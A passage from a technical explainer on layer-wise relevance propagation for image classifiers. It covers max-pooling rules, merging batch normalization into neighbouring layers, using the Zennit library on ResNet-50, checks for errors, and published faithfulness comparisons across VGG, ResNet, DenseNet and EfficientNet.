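Other researchers use the proportional rule, often by treating the max pool as an average pool. *Interpretable Feature Learning Framework for Smoking Behavior Detection* (2021), which explains a classifier that detects smoking in images, does this only in the backward pass. Replacing the layer in the forward pass too would change the function, and the output would be 2 instead of 4.

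The max-take-most rule comes from *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks* (2019), which rewrites clustering models as networks with a smooth version of the maximum. A Taylor expansion along the line where all the values rise or fall together gives value $j$ a share of $e^{\beta a_j}/\sum_i e^{\beta a_i}$. The parameter $\beta$ controls how closely the smooth function follows the true maximum. Setting $\beta$ to 0 gives the equal split, and very large values give winner-take-all. The table uses $\beta = 1$. Unlike the proportional rule, max-take-most assigns some relevance to inactive units.

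### The case for winner-take-all

The derivative of the maximum is 1 with respect to the largest value and 0 with respect to every other value, so LRP-0, written as gradient multiplied by input, becomes the winner-take-all rule at a max pool. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (Gibaru and Nyiri, 2026) extends the earlier result that LRP-0 equals the gradient multiplied by the input from ReLU networks to networks that also contain max pools. This equality does not hold under the proportional rule.

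Small changes to the values below the maximum don't affect the output, which supports assigning them no relevance. But winner-take-all assigns the maximum more relevance than the output would lose if that value were removed. Setting the 4 to zero lowers the output only to 3, the next largest value. If the window were (4, 3.99, 1, 0), removing either of the two large values would make almost no difference, while removing both would lower the output to 1. An explanation that assigns relevance to only one of them doesn't show this redundancy.

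### Deep Taylor decomposition and the proportional rule

Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) make the theoretical case for the proportional rule in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*. They derive LRP rules by expanding each neuron's relevance around a root point, an input at which that relevance is zero.

They begin with sum pooling, where $x_k = \sum_j x_j$ and the output's relevance is $x_k$. The values come from a ReLU, so none is negative, and the only root point is where they are all zero. The derivative with respect to each value is 1, so value $j$ receives $1 \cdot (x_j - 0) = x_j$. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) repeats the derivation for average pooling. It writes the relevance as $a_k c_k$, treats $c_k$ as constant and obtains $a_j c_k/N$ for each input. This is again an activation times a constant, so the same reasoning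 can continue in the layer below.

For max pooling, Montavon and colleagues use the $L^p$ norm, which equals the sum at $p = 1$ and approaches the maximum as $p$ grows. They write the relevance as

$$R_k = \Big(\sum_j x_j\Big)\cdot\frac{\|x\|_p}{\|x\|_1}\cdot d_k$$

where $d_k$ collects what comes from the layers above. The middle factor is the ratio of the pooled value to the sum, which is 4/8 for the example window. It stays the same if the values swap places or if all of them grow by the same factor, so Montavon and colleagues treat it as a constant. Only the sum remains to be decomposed, and this gives the proportional rule.

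The weak point is holding the ratio constant, because the ratio changes when a single value changes. If the 1 in the window rises to 2, the sum rises from 8 to 9 and the ratio falls from 4/8 to 4/9, so their product stays at 4. These changes cancel for every value below the maximum. Holding the ratio constant removes this cancellation, so smaller values affect the result as they would in a sum.

### Rewriting the maximum with ReLUs

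Max pooling can also be canonized, at least for two values. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* gives a small ReLU network that computes the maximum of two non-negative inputs. Leaving out an outer ReLU that has no effect, it is

$$\max(x_1, x_2) = \tfrac12\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \tfrac12\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1) + \tfrac12\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$$

At (4, 3), the three terms are 0.5, 0 and 3.5. The positive-only rule assigns all of the first term to $x_1$ and splits the third in the ratio 4 to 3, into 2 and 1.5. LRP-0 splits the first term into 2 and −1.5, which cancels the share of $x_2$ in the third. With an output relevance of 4, the results are:

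| Treatment | $x_1 = 4$ | $x_2 = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Max pool, winner-take-all | 4 | 0 |
| Max pool, proportional | 2.29 | 1.71 |
| ReLU network, LRP-0 | 4 | 0 |
| ReLU network, positive-only | 2.5 | 1.5 |

So LRP-0 reproduces winner-take-all, while the positive-only rule gives a split close to the proportional one. This suggests using the winner-take-all rule for pooling layers when the surrounding convolutions use LRP-0, and the proportional rule when they use the positive-only rule.

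For larger windows, the rewriting does not determine a single relevance distribution, because the network compares the values in pairs and the order of the pairs affects the result. For the window (4, 3, 1, 0) with a relevance of 8, the positive-only rule gives (4.38, 2.63, 1, 0) if the first round compares 4 with 3 and 1 with 0, but (4.38, 3, 0.63, 0) if it compares 4 with 1 and 3 with 0.

### Ties and smooth heatmaps

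*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* recommends the proportional rule because it makes the explanation continuous, so that nearly identical inputs get nearly identical explanations. Under winner-take-all, a change from (4, 3.99) to (4, 4.01) moves all the relevance from the first value to the second, while under the proportional rule the relevance barely changes. The tutorial also advises people who train their own networks to prefer sum or average pooling, which avoids the discontinuity but changes the function the network computes.

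It also tracks the explanations as a handwritten digit moves across the image. Gradient-based relevance varied strongly between positions, while the deep Taylor rules changed fairly smoothly. That comparison covers whole methods, so it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from pooling.

Gibaru and Nyiri point out that relevance may jump under every rule they study when a different input becomes the maximum in a max pool. This includes the positive-only rule, which stays continuous where a ReLU switches on or off. But in their test on VGG-16, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 changed the LRP-0 heatmap by 1.5% and the heatmaps from the other rules by only 0.06% to 0.11%. Jumps at the max pools therefore seem to matter little under such tiny noise. One likely reason is that neighbouring values in a feature map depend on mostly the same pixels, so relevance that switches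 between them does not move far in the image.

Exact ties occur in images, although they would have probability zero if the values varied freely. A patch of uniform colour gives the same activation at every position, and software typically sends all the relevance to the first of the tied values. With 2×2 windows, this is the top left position of each window, so the relevance forms a regular grid. For the tied window (4, 4, 1, 0), the 8 units of relevance could instead be split equally between the tied values, as (4, 4, 0, 0). The proportional rule gives (3.56, 3.56, 0.89, 0) and needs no special treatment of ties. It needs a small $\varepsilon$ only when the whole window is zero, to avoid dividing zero by zero.

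### Overlapping windows

ResNet-50 has one max pool, near the image, with 3×3 windows that move two positions at a time. Neighbouring windows overlap, so a value can receive relevance from several of them, and LRP adds up what it receives. For example, take a single row with the values 1, 2, 5, 3 and 1, and two windows of three values that share the 5. Both output 5, and suppose each has a relevance of 5:

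| Rule | 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Proportional | 0.63 | 1.25 | 5.90 | 1.67 | 0.56 |
| Equal | 1.67 | 1.67 | 3.33 | 1.67 | 1.67 |

Even the equal split gives the shared position more relevance. In two dimensions, a position can belong to one, two or four windows, so the proportional and equal rules produce the same uneven pattern on a uniform map as the strided 3×3 convolution in the previous section.

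The choice of rule matters less in ResNet-50 than in VGG-16. A window of ResNet-50's max pool covers only 11×11 pixels of a 224×224 image, so no rule can move relevance far. VGG-16 has five max pools, and neighbouring inputs to the last one are 16 pixels apart.

### Global average pooling before the classifier

ResNet and DenseNet apply a global average pool before the classifier. The pool reduces each channel's map, usually 7×7, to one number, and the classifier computes a weighted sum of these numbers. How LRP divides a channel's relevance among the positions in its map determines where in the image that relevance goes.

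For example, suppose two channels have four positions each. The first has values (4, 0, 0, 0) and a classifier weight of 3, and the second has values (1, 1, 1, 1) and a weight of −1. Both average 1, so the score is 2 and LRP-0 gives the channels relevances of 3 and −1. Splitting these in proportion to the values gives (3, 0, 0, 0) and (−0.25, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25). Summing over the channels gives the four positions relevances of 2.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25.

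This is also what Grad-CAM computes at this layer before it discards negative values, provided LRP-0 counts the classifier's bias. An equal split would give every position 0.5 and lose all information about location at this layer, which is a much stronger argument against it than any that arises in a 2×2 window.

### What the measurements compare

No published experiment seems to compare winner-take-all with the proportional rule quantitatively within LRP. Otsuki and colleagues' ablations, for instance, vary how relevance is split at skip connections but not the pooling rule. Three experiments make similar comparisons with other explanation methods.

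Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, test RectGrad, a gradient method that blocks the gradient at units where the activation times the gradient falls below a threshold. They pasted the same 10×10 patch of random noise into the upper left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image, so the patch held no information about the class. The version with proportional pooling put the least attribution on the patch. Ordinary RectGrad, which handles pooling as the gradient does, also did well. The paper introduces proportional pooling mainly to improve how the heatmaps look.

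*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), by contrast, provides some evidence for a winner-take-all treatment of max pooling. It splits a network into the difference of two convex functions, with a parameter $\alpha$ controlling the split, and compares winner-take-all with a smoother alternative. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the gradients are scaled copies of the ordinary ones, so the pooling treatment cannot affect them. The treatment had the largest effect at 0.30 and 0.35, where winner-take-all mostly scored better across the methods and metrics.

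*Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) softens both the ReLUs and the max pools in the backward pass, so its results do not show the effect of pooling alone. In one comparison with the plain gradient, infidelity (lower is better) fell from 8.9 to 6.3. One faithfulness correlation rose from 0.105 to 0.119 and another fell from 0.185 to 0.164, but both changes are much smaller than the reported spreads of 0.33 to 0.43.

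These results conflict, and none comes from an experiment that used LRP's rules in the other layers. Researchers using LRP still choose how to handle pooling based on argument and on how the heatmaps look.

### Moving batch normalization past a pool

Sometimes a pooling layer separates batch normalization from the linear layer that should absorb it. Whether the two can change places depends on the kind of pool. For a channel that computes $sx + t$:

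$$\mathrm{avg}(sx + t) = s\,\mathrm{avg}(x) + t$$

$$\max(sx + t) = \begin{cases} s\max(x) + t & \text{if } s > 0 \\ s\min(x) + t & \text{if } s < 0 \end{cases}$$

Batch normalization can always move past an average pool that has no padding. If the pool includes zero padding in its average, a shift applied before pooling affects only the real values, as with padded convolutions. Suppose a window holds the values 1 and 3 and two zeros of padding, and the normalization adds 1. Normalizing first gives $(2 + 4 + 0 + 0)/4 = 1.5$, but pooling first gives $1 + 1 = 2$. Both orders give the same result if the pool excludes the padding from its average.

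Batch normalization and a max pool can be swapped only if the normalization's scale is positive. For example, a channel that computes $-2x + 6$ turns the window (4, 3, 1, 0) into (−2, 0, 4, 6), whose maximum is 6. Pooling first would select 4 and output −2. To preserve the function, a channel with a negative scale would need a minimum pool. This problem doesn't arise in ResNet-50 because the batch normalization before its max pool directly follows a convolution and can be merged into that convolution.

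Swapping the order of normalization and pooling can change the explanation even when the swap is valid. If normalization adds 4 to each value in the window (4, 3, 1, 0) before pooling, the pool receives (8, 7, 5, 4), and the proportional rule divides 8 units of relevance into 2.67, 2.33, 1.67 and 1.33. With normalization after the pool, the shares are 4, 3, 1 and 0. Winner-take-all assigns the same shares in either order when the normalization's scale is positive.

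### The end of a DenseNet

Pahde and colleagues note that the chain at the end of a DenseNet (batch normalization, ReLU, global average pool, classifier) can be merged too. The ReLU has to stay before the pool, because the two do not commute: for the values 4 and −4, applying the ReLU first gives an average of 2, and averaging first gives 0. The merge therefore takes three steps:

1. Replace the ReLU with a threshold ReLU, which moves the normalization after it.
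2. Move the normalization past the average pool, which has no padding.
3. Merge it into the classifier with the formula for batch normalization before a linear layer.

For example, suppose a channel has the values (5, 1, 4, 2), the normalization $x - 3$ and a classifier weight of 4. In the original network, the ReLU outputs (2, 0, 1, 0), the average is 0.75 and the score is 3. In the canonized network, the threshold ReLU outputs (5, 3, 4, 3) and the average is 3.75. The merged classifier has a weight of 4 and a bias of −12, so the score is again $15 - 12 = 3$.

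As in the dense layers, units that are off can receive relevance after canonization. Under the positive-only rule, the original layout assigns relevance of 2, 0, 1 and 0 to the four positions. The canonized layout assigns 1, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.6, so 40% of the relevance is at positions where the unit is off.

The effect can be much larger on a 7×7 map. If three positions have the value 5 and the other 46 are inactive, the threshold ReLU outputs 3 at each of those 46. The three active positions then receive about 10% of the channel's relevance, compared with all of it before the merge.

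## Canonizing a pretrained network in software

ResNet-50 has 53 batch normalization layers, 16 residual additions, a max pool and a global average pool, so it needs most of the treatments described so far. Zennit, now at version 1.0.0, has a ready-made class for canonizing torchvision's implementation of the network.

PyTorch builds networks from modules, which are objects that hold one layer or a group of layers. *Software for dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Zennit library attaches hooks to these modules. When the backward pass reaches a module, the hook replaces the gradient with the relevance that the module's rule assigns. An addition written with a plus sign in the network's code is not a module, so no rule can attach to it.

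### A ResNet-50 step by step

The tutorial Zennit's *Image Classification with VGG and ResNet* explains a ResNet-18. For a ResNet-50, only the model changes:

```python
model = resnet50(weights=ResNet50_Weights.DEFAULT).eval()
composite = EpsilonPlusFlat(canonizers=[ResNetCanonizer()])
target = torch.eye(1000)[[437]]        # class 437 is "lighthouse"

with Gradient(model=model, composite=composite) as attributor:
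    output, relevance = attributor(data, target)

heatmap = relevance.sum(1)             # add up the colour channels
```

1. The call to `eval()` switches the network to inference mode.
2. At the start of the `with` block, the canonizer merges each batch normalization layer into the convolution before it. Torchvision builds these convolutions without biases, so every bias they now have comes from batch normalization.
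3. The canonizer adds a Sum module to each of the 16 blocks. It also replaces the block's forward method with one that calls this module instead of adding the two values directly.
4. The composite assigns the rules. This has to come after canonization because the Sum modules did not exist before. EpsilonPlusFlat uses the positive-only rule for convolutions and the epsilon rule for the fully connected layer. The first convolution gets the flat rule, which divides relevance equally among a neuron's inputs.
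5. The attributor runs the forward and backward passes.
6. At the end of the block, Zennit removes its hooks, restores the original parameters and deletes the replacement forward methods, which brings back the originals.

The target is 1 for the lighthouse class and 0 elsewhere, so the backward pass starts with one unit of relevance rather than the class score. Multiplying the heatmap by the score gives the version described in the first section. A negative score reverses the sign of every value in the heatmap.

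Another composite, EpsilonGammaBox, uses a rule for bounded inputs for the first convolution and the gamma rule with $\gamma = 0.25$ for the later ones. The user must supply the lowest and highest possible pixel values. After the usual ImageNet normalization, these are about −2.12 and 2.25 for the red channel. The tutorial computes them for each channel, while Zennit's *Getting started* page uses −3 and 3.

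The forward pass has to run inside the `with` block too. If the user computes the output before activating the composite, the backward pass uses a computation graph without Zennit's hooks. Users should save the model's parameters outside the block because, according to Zennit's documentation, a file saved inside it will contain the modified network. They should also avoid explaining images with the same model in several threads at once, because some rules briefly change its weights during the backward pass.

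The tutorial page's switch for trained weights is off by default, so its heatmaps come from networks with random weights and don't show what a correct result looks like.

### What happens to layers without a rule

If a composite has no rule for a module, Zennit uses the ordinary gradient. In the built-in LRP composites, the defaults are:

| Component | Default rule | Effect on relevance |
|---|---|---|
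| Batch normalization, not merged | None | Multiplied by the layer's slope |
| Addition written with a plus sign | None | Copied in full to both paths |
| Sum module | Norm | Split in proportion to the signed values |
| Average pooling | Norm | Split in proportion to the activations |
| Max pooling | None | Sent to the largest value |
| Activation function | Pass | Unchanged |

The documentation for Zennit 0.5.1 already describes these defaults, so they predate version 1.0.0. In version 0.4.6, EpsilonPlusFlat accepted only canonizers as an argument. By 0.5.0, the built-in composites also accepted extra rules, so a user could override the defaults without writing a new composite, for example by adding Pass for batch normalization.

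For max pooling, the ordinary gradient already gives the winner-take-all rule. Assigning Norm to a max pool, as the tutorial does in one VGG-11 example, gives the same result. Norm multiplies each input by its gradient and divides by the output, so the largest value still receives all the relevance. A user who wants the proportional rule has to implement it.

The gradient is also correct for concatenation, cropping and constant padding, which only move values around. A ReLU written as a function call usually causes no problem in the backward pass either, because its slope is 1 for active units, and inactive units usually have no relevance.

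The gradient is wrong for an addition. The tutorial also shows a ResNet-18 setup without a canonizer, which uses Pass for batch normalization and assigns no rule to the additions. It describes this as attributing the two paths equally, but each addition doubles the total relevance, which multiplies it by 256 over the eight blocks.

In June 2022, the repository's owner proposed that Zennit warn users when it falls back to the gradient. The proposal was still open in May 2024.

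### How Zennit finds the pairs to merge

Zennit has two general canonizers for batch normalization. SequentialMergeBatchNorm lists the network's modules in the order the code registered them, and merges each batch normalization layer that comes right after a linear layer in this list. NamedMergeBatchNorm takes the names of the layers to merge from the user. ResNetCanonizer uses the same search as SequentialMergeBatchNorm.

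The automatic search doesn't track how data moves through the network, so it works only if the list reflects the order of execution. It can fail when an activation is a function call, because the activation is then missing from the list. Suppose a network applies a convolution, a ReLU written as a function call, and a normalization that computes $2x + 3$. If the convolution outputs −1, the ReLU changes this to 0 and the normalization gives 3. But the convolution and the normalization are adjacent in the list, so the search merges them. The merged convolution outputs $2(-1) + 3 = 1$, which the ReLU leaves unchanged, so the result is 1 instead of 3.

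Reusing one ReLU module in several places has the same effect, since a module registered once appears only once in the list. Torchvision's ResNet blocks reuse their ReLU, but each normalization directly follows its convolution, so the search still finds the right pairs.

An addition missing from the list can also cause a mistaken merge. In some ResNet variants, each block begins with batch normalization, which acts on the sum from the previous block. If the activations are function calls, the previous block's last convolution comes just before this normalization in the list. If the skip connection carries 5, the convolution outputs −4 and the normalization computes $2x + 1$, the original network gives $2(5 - 4) + 1 = 3$. After the mistaken merge, the convolution outputs −7, and adding the skip connection gives −2.

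The search can also miss a valid pair or match the wrong modules if they are registered in an unusual order. NamedMergeBatchNorm avoids the search, but the user must give the right names. Its formula is only correct for merging a normalization into layers that come before it, so the result would be wrong if the user named a later convolution.

Some pretrained networks, especially those for object detection, use a frozen version of batch normalization that never updates its statistics. Torchvision implements it as a separate class, so software that searches for the standard class will skip it. The pull request *Add torchvision.ops.FrozenBatchNorm2d to types* proposes adding it to the types that Zennit recognizes, because it stores the same values as the standard class and the existing merge would work.

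Leaving the network in training mode causes a different error. For the channel that computes $-2z + 5$, a batch in which $z$ is 1 and 3 should give 3 and −1. After merging, the convolution already produces these values, so the leftover normalization layer should leave them unchanged. In training mode, it instead subtracts the batch mean of 1 and divides by the batch standard deviation of 2, giving 1 and −1. This removes the effect of the learned scale and shift on the size and position of the values.

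### DenseNet and EfficientNet

Zennit 1.0.0 has model-specific canonizers only for VGG and ResNet. The DenseNet canonizers described earlier are still a proposal, and there is none for EfficientNet.

The automatic search is no substitute on a DenseNet. The first dense layer ends with a convolution that produces 32 channels, and the next module in the list is the second layer's normalization, which normalizes 96. The search would pair them and try to scale 32 filters with 96 values. *Densenet canonizations* adds a size check to prevent this.

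The Norm rule also cannot attach to DenseNet's global average pool because the pool, like the last ReLU, is a function call. The pool therefore defaults to splitting relevance equally among positions, and the ReLU discards the share of any position where its output is zero. If a channel has the values (4, 0, 0, 0) and a relevance of 3, each position gets 0.75, but only the first keeps it, so 2.25 units are lost. If several positions have positive values, they all get the same amount, however large those values are. This happens before relevance reaches any dense block, so the stopgap suggested in the issue tracker, assigning the epsilon rule to batch normalization, cannot fix it.

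In an EfficientNet, the search should find the batch normalization layers, because torchvision groups each one with its convolution. However, the additions and the multiplications by gates are not modules. At each multiplication, the gradient gives each factor the relevance multiplied by the other factor. For the earlier feature of 4 and gate of 0.25, one unit of relevance becomes 0.25 for the feature and 4 for the gate. A user therefore needs a custom canonizer that turns both operations into modules, and a rule for the gate.

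### Captum, iNNvestigate and other toolkits

In a table comparing toolkits, Anders and colleagues list only Zennit as having canonization. Captum, another PyTorch library, has many explanation methods besides LRP, but they list it as offering only LRP's epsilon rule and no way to map rules to layers. They say iNNvestigate, which works with TensorFlow and Keras, has the common LRP rules and ready-made assignments of rules to layers but is hard to adapt to new architectures.

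This is the developers' assessment of their own competitors. Parts of it may also describe old releases, because a first version of the paper appeared in 2021. A toolkit with only the epsilon rule also has less need to merge layers, provided that $\varepsilon$ is small and the toolkit counts biases and handles batch normalization and additions correctly.

Other tools avoid some weaknesses of Zennit's approach. The Julia package documented in Julia-XAI's *API Reference* has a function that flattens a model and merges its batch normalization, and by default the package checks whether a model is compatible with LRP before explaining it. LXT, a PyTorch toolkit for Transformers, provides replacements for function calls as well as modules, so operations that aren't modules can also have rules.

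### Checking the result

The first check is whether canonization preserved the outputs. As Zennit's *Writing Custom Canonizers* points out, if a canonizer changes the output, the explanation belongs to the modified function. The second is whether any batch normalization layer is still active. Zennit leaves merged layers in place, so counting them doesn't help, but their parameters show whether they still do anything:

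```python
images = torch.randn(8, 3, 224, 224, requires_grad=True)
before = model(images)

with composite.context(model) as canonized:
    after = canonized(images)
    for name, m in canonized.named_modules():
        if "BatchNorm" in type(m).__name__:
            s = m.weight / (m.running_var + m.eps).sqrt()
            t = m.bias - s * m.running_mean
            if (s - 1).abs().max() > 1e-4 or t.abs().max() > 1e-4:
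                print("still active:", name)

print((before - after).abs().max())
```

Searching by part of the class name also catches the frozen version of batch normalization. The test should compare all 1,000 class scores on real images as well as random ones. Checking that every module is in inference mode also helps, because a merged layer's parameters look correct even when training mode makes the layer active.

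If the outputs differ slightly, the comparison can be repeated in double precision. A rounding error will then almost vanish, but an error will remain if the software failed to set the constant $\delta$ to zero after merging. The longest path through ResNet-50 has 49 leftover layers, so the combined error from $\delta$ is on the order of 0.02%.

Equal outputs cannot reveal a bare addition or an unmerged layer, since neither changes the function. These errors show up in the total relevance at each layer. To record it, one can attach a forward hook to each block that tells PyTorch to keep the gradient of the block's output, and then call `output.backward()` inside the composite's context. The stored gradients are the relevances, and their sums should follow a pattern that the user can explain:

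| Change in total relevance | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Doubles at every block | The additions have no rule |
| Changes by irregular factors, sometimes with a change of sign | Batch normalization is active and has no rule |
| Changes gradually, but stays constant when biases are left out | Biases absorb relevance |

Zennit's rules include biases in the denominator by default. Setting `zero_params='bias'` leaves them out, so their effect can be separated from a coding error without altering the model. If the starting relevance is 1, the total should then stay close to 1, with one exception under the positive-only rule. If a neuron's inputs contribute −1 and its bias contributes 3, the neuron is active only because of the bias. Without the bias, there are no positive contributions to receive the neuron's relevance, so that relevance is lost.

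With biases included, the share of relevance they absorb in a layer is one minus the ratio of the total leaving the layer to the total entering it, apart from a small loss to the stabilizing term. If each of 49 layers in a plain stack lost 10%, only about 0.6% of the relevance would reach the image. The heatmap would not show this loss, because plotting code usually scales the colours to the largest value. In August 2023, the repository's owner filed a bug report titled "Canonizers: BatchNorm loses bias relevance" in Zennit's issue tracker, and the report was still open in May 2024.

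Relevance totals can stay constant even when the explanation is wrong, for example when an average pool divides relevance equally. Users should therefore also print the list of modules, as the tutorial does, and compare it with the types that the composite covers. To confirm that Zennit has restored the network, they can run the model again after the `with` block. On the same hardware, the outputs should match the originals exactly.

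## What canonization does to faithfulness and other measures of explanation quality

A canonized network that passes the checks in the previous section gives the same outputs as the original, but its heatmaps may be better or worse. Three studies from 2020 to 2023 compare heatmaps before and after canonization. They show a large gain in faithfulness for DenseNets, little or no gain for VGG and in most comparisons for ResNets, and mixed results for EfficientNets.

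### Comparing heatmaps by eye

Guillemot and colleagues trained small networks on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They compared merging batch normalization with passing relevance straight through it, using the positive-only rule in the hidden layers. They used no numerical score, but described an ideal heatmap that would pick out an object's contours and important shapes as a human eye would, marking them in strong red and leaving the background white.

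A convolutional MNIST network with batch normalization before every convolution reached an accuracy of 99.24%. Merging the batch normalization layers barely changed its heatmaps, mainly by slightly reducing the relevance inside the loops of digits such as 0 and 9.

The CIFAR-10 network had seven convolutional layers, each directly followed by batch normalization, and reached 93.78% accuracy. Merging made the objects stand out more clearly in the heatmaps. Pass-through already did well when the background was uniform and very different in colour from the object, but less well when the colours were similar. Its heatmaps were poor for a frog, a horse and a deer in front of uneven backgrounds. Merging improved these heatmaps a great deal, though they were still less clear than the others.

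In a network laid out this way, merging changes a positive-only heatmap only if some batch normalization scales are negative or the rule counts biases. Guillemot and colleagues count positive biases, which may explain the better contrast. Suppose the inputs to a neuron over a plain background contribute a total of 1, those to a neuron at the object's edge contribute 9, and both neurons have a merged bias of 3. The background neuron then passes on a quarter of its relevance and the edge neuron three quarters. If relevance instead passed unchanged through batch normalization, and the convolution had no bias of its own, both neurons would pass on all of it. The merged heatmap therefore has a paler background, but its appearance doesn't show whether the network relied on the background.

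Neither treatment worked for fully connected networks with batch normalization. The heatmaps highlighted all the pixels in the middle of the image, whether the normalization came before or after the activation. A fully connected network without batch normalization had similar accuracy and gave usable heatmaps. Guillemot and colleagues suspect that MNIST is the cause, because its digits always occupy the same part of the image, and they advise caution when combining fully connected layers with batch normalization.

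In one experiment, the explanation for a convolutional network without batch normalization highlighted the whole stroke of a digit, while the explanation for a network with batch normalization highlighted only the edges. The two networks were trained separately and compute different functions, so this difference is not an effect of merging batch normalization into a neighboring layer.

### The first measurements

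In *Measurably Stronger Explanation Reliability via Model Canonization*, Franz Motzkus, Leander Weber and Sebastian Lapuschkin observed that earlier evidence for canonization was only qualitative. They reported a measurable benefit on VGG-16 and ResNet-18 with batch normalization.

Pahde and colleagues then measured the effect on more architectures. Lapuschkin co-wrote both papers, and both came largely from Fraunhofer HHI in Berlin, so this was not an independent replication.

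They explained the predictions of pretrained models from PyTorch's collection for 50 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, with up to 640 images per class. Most ImageNet objects are in the centre of the picture, so a heatmap that always highlights the centre will seem to locate them well. To check for this, they fine-tuned the models on Pascal VOC 2012, whose images often contain several objects, and used 1,449 validation images with object outlines. Their supplement adds results for four of the models on ten classes of MS COCO, which also has varied scenes.

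They used three ways of assigning rules:

- Excitation Backprop is equivalent to the positive-only rule in every layer.
- The epsilon-plus composite uses the positive-only rule for convolutions and the epsilon rule for fully connected layers.
- The alpha-2-beta-1 composite doubles the positive contributions and subtracts the negative ones once in convolutions, and uses the epsilon rule for fully connected layers.

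They scored the heatmaps on AoPC and several other measures:

| Measure | What it captures | Better |
|---|---|---|
| AoPC | Average fall in the class score after removing top-ranked regions | Higher |
| Faithfulness correlation | Correlation between the relevance of random sets of pixels and the fall in output after replacing them | Higher |
| Relevance mass accuracy | Share of all relevance that lies on the object | Higher |
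| Relevance rank accuracy | For an object of K pixels, the share of the K top-ranked pixels that lie on it | Higher |
| Sparseness | Gini index of the heatmap, which is 0 for equal values and approaches 1 when a single pixel has everything | Higher |
| Average and maximum sensitivity | Change in the heatmap after small random changes to the image | Lower |
| Random-logit score | Similarity between the heatmap and one for a random other class | Lower |

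The reported random-logit scores must be similarities, although the paper describes the test as measuring a distance. Lower scores count as better, and several are exactly 1.00.

For example, suppose an image has four pixels with relevances of 5, 1, 3 and 1, and the object covers the first two. The object's pixels hold 6 of the 10 units of relevance, so the mass accuracy is 0.6. The two most relevant pixels are the first and third, and only the first is on the object, so the rank accuracy is 0.5. The Gini index of the four relevances is 0.35.

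### Area over the perturbation curve

The AoPC scores on ImageNet before and after canonization were:

| Network | Excitation Backprop | Alpha-2-beta-1 | Epsilon-plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.35 → 0.36 | 0.38 → 0.39 | 0.36 → 0.39 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.29 → 0.29 | 0.32 → 0.32 | 0.30 → 0.30 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.24 → 0.36 | 0.37 → 0.37 | 0.37 → 0.37 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.24 → 0.27 | 0.29 → 0.20 | 0.28 → 0.30 |
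| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.20 → 0.19 | 0.15 → 0.13 | 0.13 → 0.24 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.15 → 0.31 | 0.25 → 0.33 | 0.26 → 0.33 |
| DenseNet-161 | 0.05 → 0.30 | 0.25 → 0.32 | 0.25 → 0.32 |

The DenseNet result is the most convincing. AoPC rose under all three methods on both networks, and in all nine DenseNet comparisons on Pascal VOC and MS COCO. The smallest gain was 0.05. The result also fits the poor DenseNet-121 heatmaps that Zennit users saw without canonization.

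The fall in AoPC on EfficientNet under alpha-2-beta-1 is also consistent, occurring for both networks on ImageNet and Pascal VOC. For EfficientNet-B0, the fall was larger on MS COCO, from 0.21 to 0.11. Canonization can therefore make an explanation less faithful by this measure, and not just by chance. The large gain for EfficientNet-B4 under epsilon-plus did not carry over to Pascal VOC, where AoPC rose only from 0.15 to 0.16.

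For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, canonization improved only Excitation Backprop. This is puzzling because Excitation Backprop differs from epsilon-plus only in the rule for the final classifier layer. If the uncanonized convolutions had handled relevance badly in general, epsilon-plus should have scored poorly too, but it already scored 0.37 without canonization. On Pascal VOC, Excitation Backprop gained only 0.03, so the improvement may depend on the model's particular weights.

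AoPC is well suited to comparing heatmaps before and after canonization. Both versions of the network give the same score to every altered image, so any difference in AoPC comes from how the heatmaps rank the regions. The objection that altered images look unlike the training data still applies, since different rankings remove different regions and one may produce images less like that data than the other.

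AoPC is not a fair way to compare explanations across architectures. If a network's score falls slowly whichever regions are removed, even the best possible ranking gets a low AoPC. Under epsilon-plus, a canonized DenseNet-121 has an AoPC of 0.33 and a canonized ResNet-18 has an AoPC of 0.30, but this doesn't show that LRP explains the DenseNet better.

The comparison is also valid only if canonization preserved the function that the network computes. The published formula for the threshold ReLU has a sign error, and code with the same error would produce heatmaps for a different network. The code was probably correct, because canonization doubled the AoPC of DenseNet-121 under Excitation Backprop, which would be unlikely with heatmaps for the wrong network.

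### Several changes at once

Some of these results are hard to interpret because canonization can change more than batch normalization. VGG-16 is the simplest case because it has no skip connections, so its gains of 0.01 to 0.03 come only from merging batch normalization. Pahde and colleagues report no margins of error, and the smallest of these gains are close to the rounding error.

The gain from canonization depends on how the software handled batch normalization in the uncanonized model. Guillemot and colleagues passed relevance through it unchanged, but Zennit by default multiplies relevance by the layer's slope. Two channels that each carry one unit of relevance and have slopes of 0.5 and 2 end up with 0.5 and 2 units, so the second counts four times as much. If the uncanonized runs used this default, a pass-through rule might have produced part of the gain without any merging. Testing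 pass-through as a third condition would show how much.

For ResNets, Zennit's canonizer also uses a signed split of relevance at additions instead of copying it. If the experiment used this canonizer, it changed how LRP handles both batch normalization and skip connections. A constant AoPC could then mean that neither change mattered, or that one helped and the other hurt. Pahde and colleagues attribute the checkerboard pattern in the ResNet-50 heatmaps to the downsampling shortcuts, which canonization does not remove.

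The DenseNet gains could have a second cause. *Densenet canonizations*, Yolcu's proposed code, also corrects Zennit's equal split of relevance at the global average pool. If the uncanonized DenseNets had this fault, some of the gains came from correcting it.

It is also unclear which of that code's two merging orders produced the scores. Merging backward first seems to work better, so if the experiments used the other order, the table understates how well canonization can work on a DenseNet.

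In EfficientNets, the gates remain after merging and distort relevance unless they have their own rule. The fall under alpha-2-beta-1 may have happened because two errors partly offset each other until the merge removed one of them. Testing this would require a proper rule for the gates.

### The other measures

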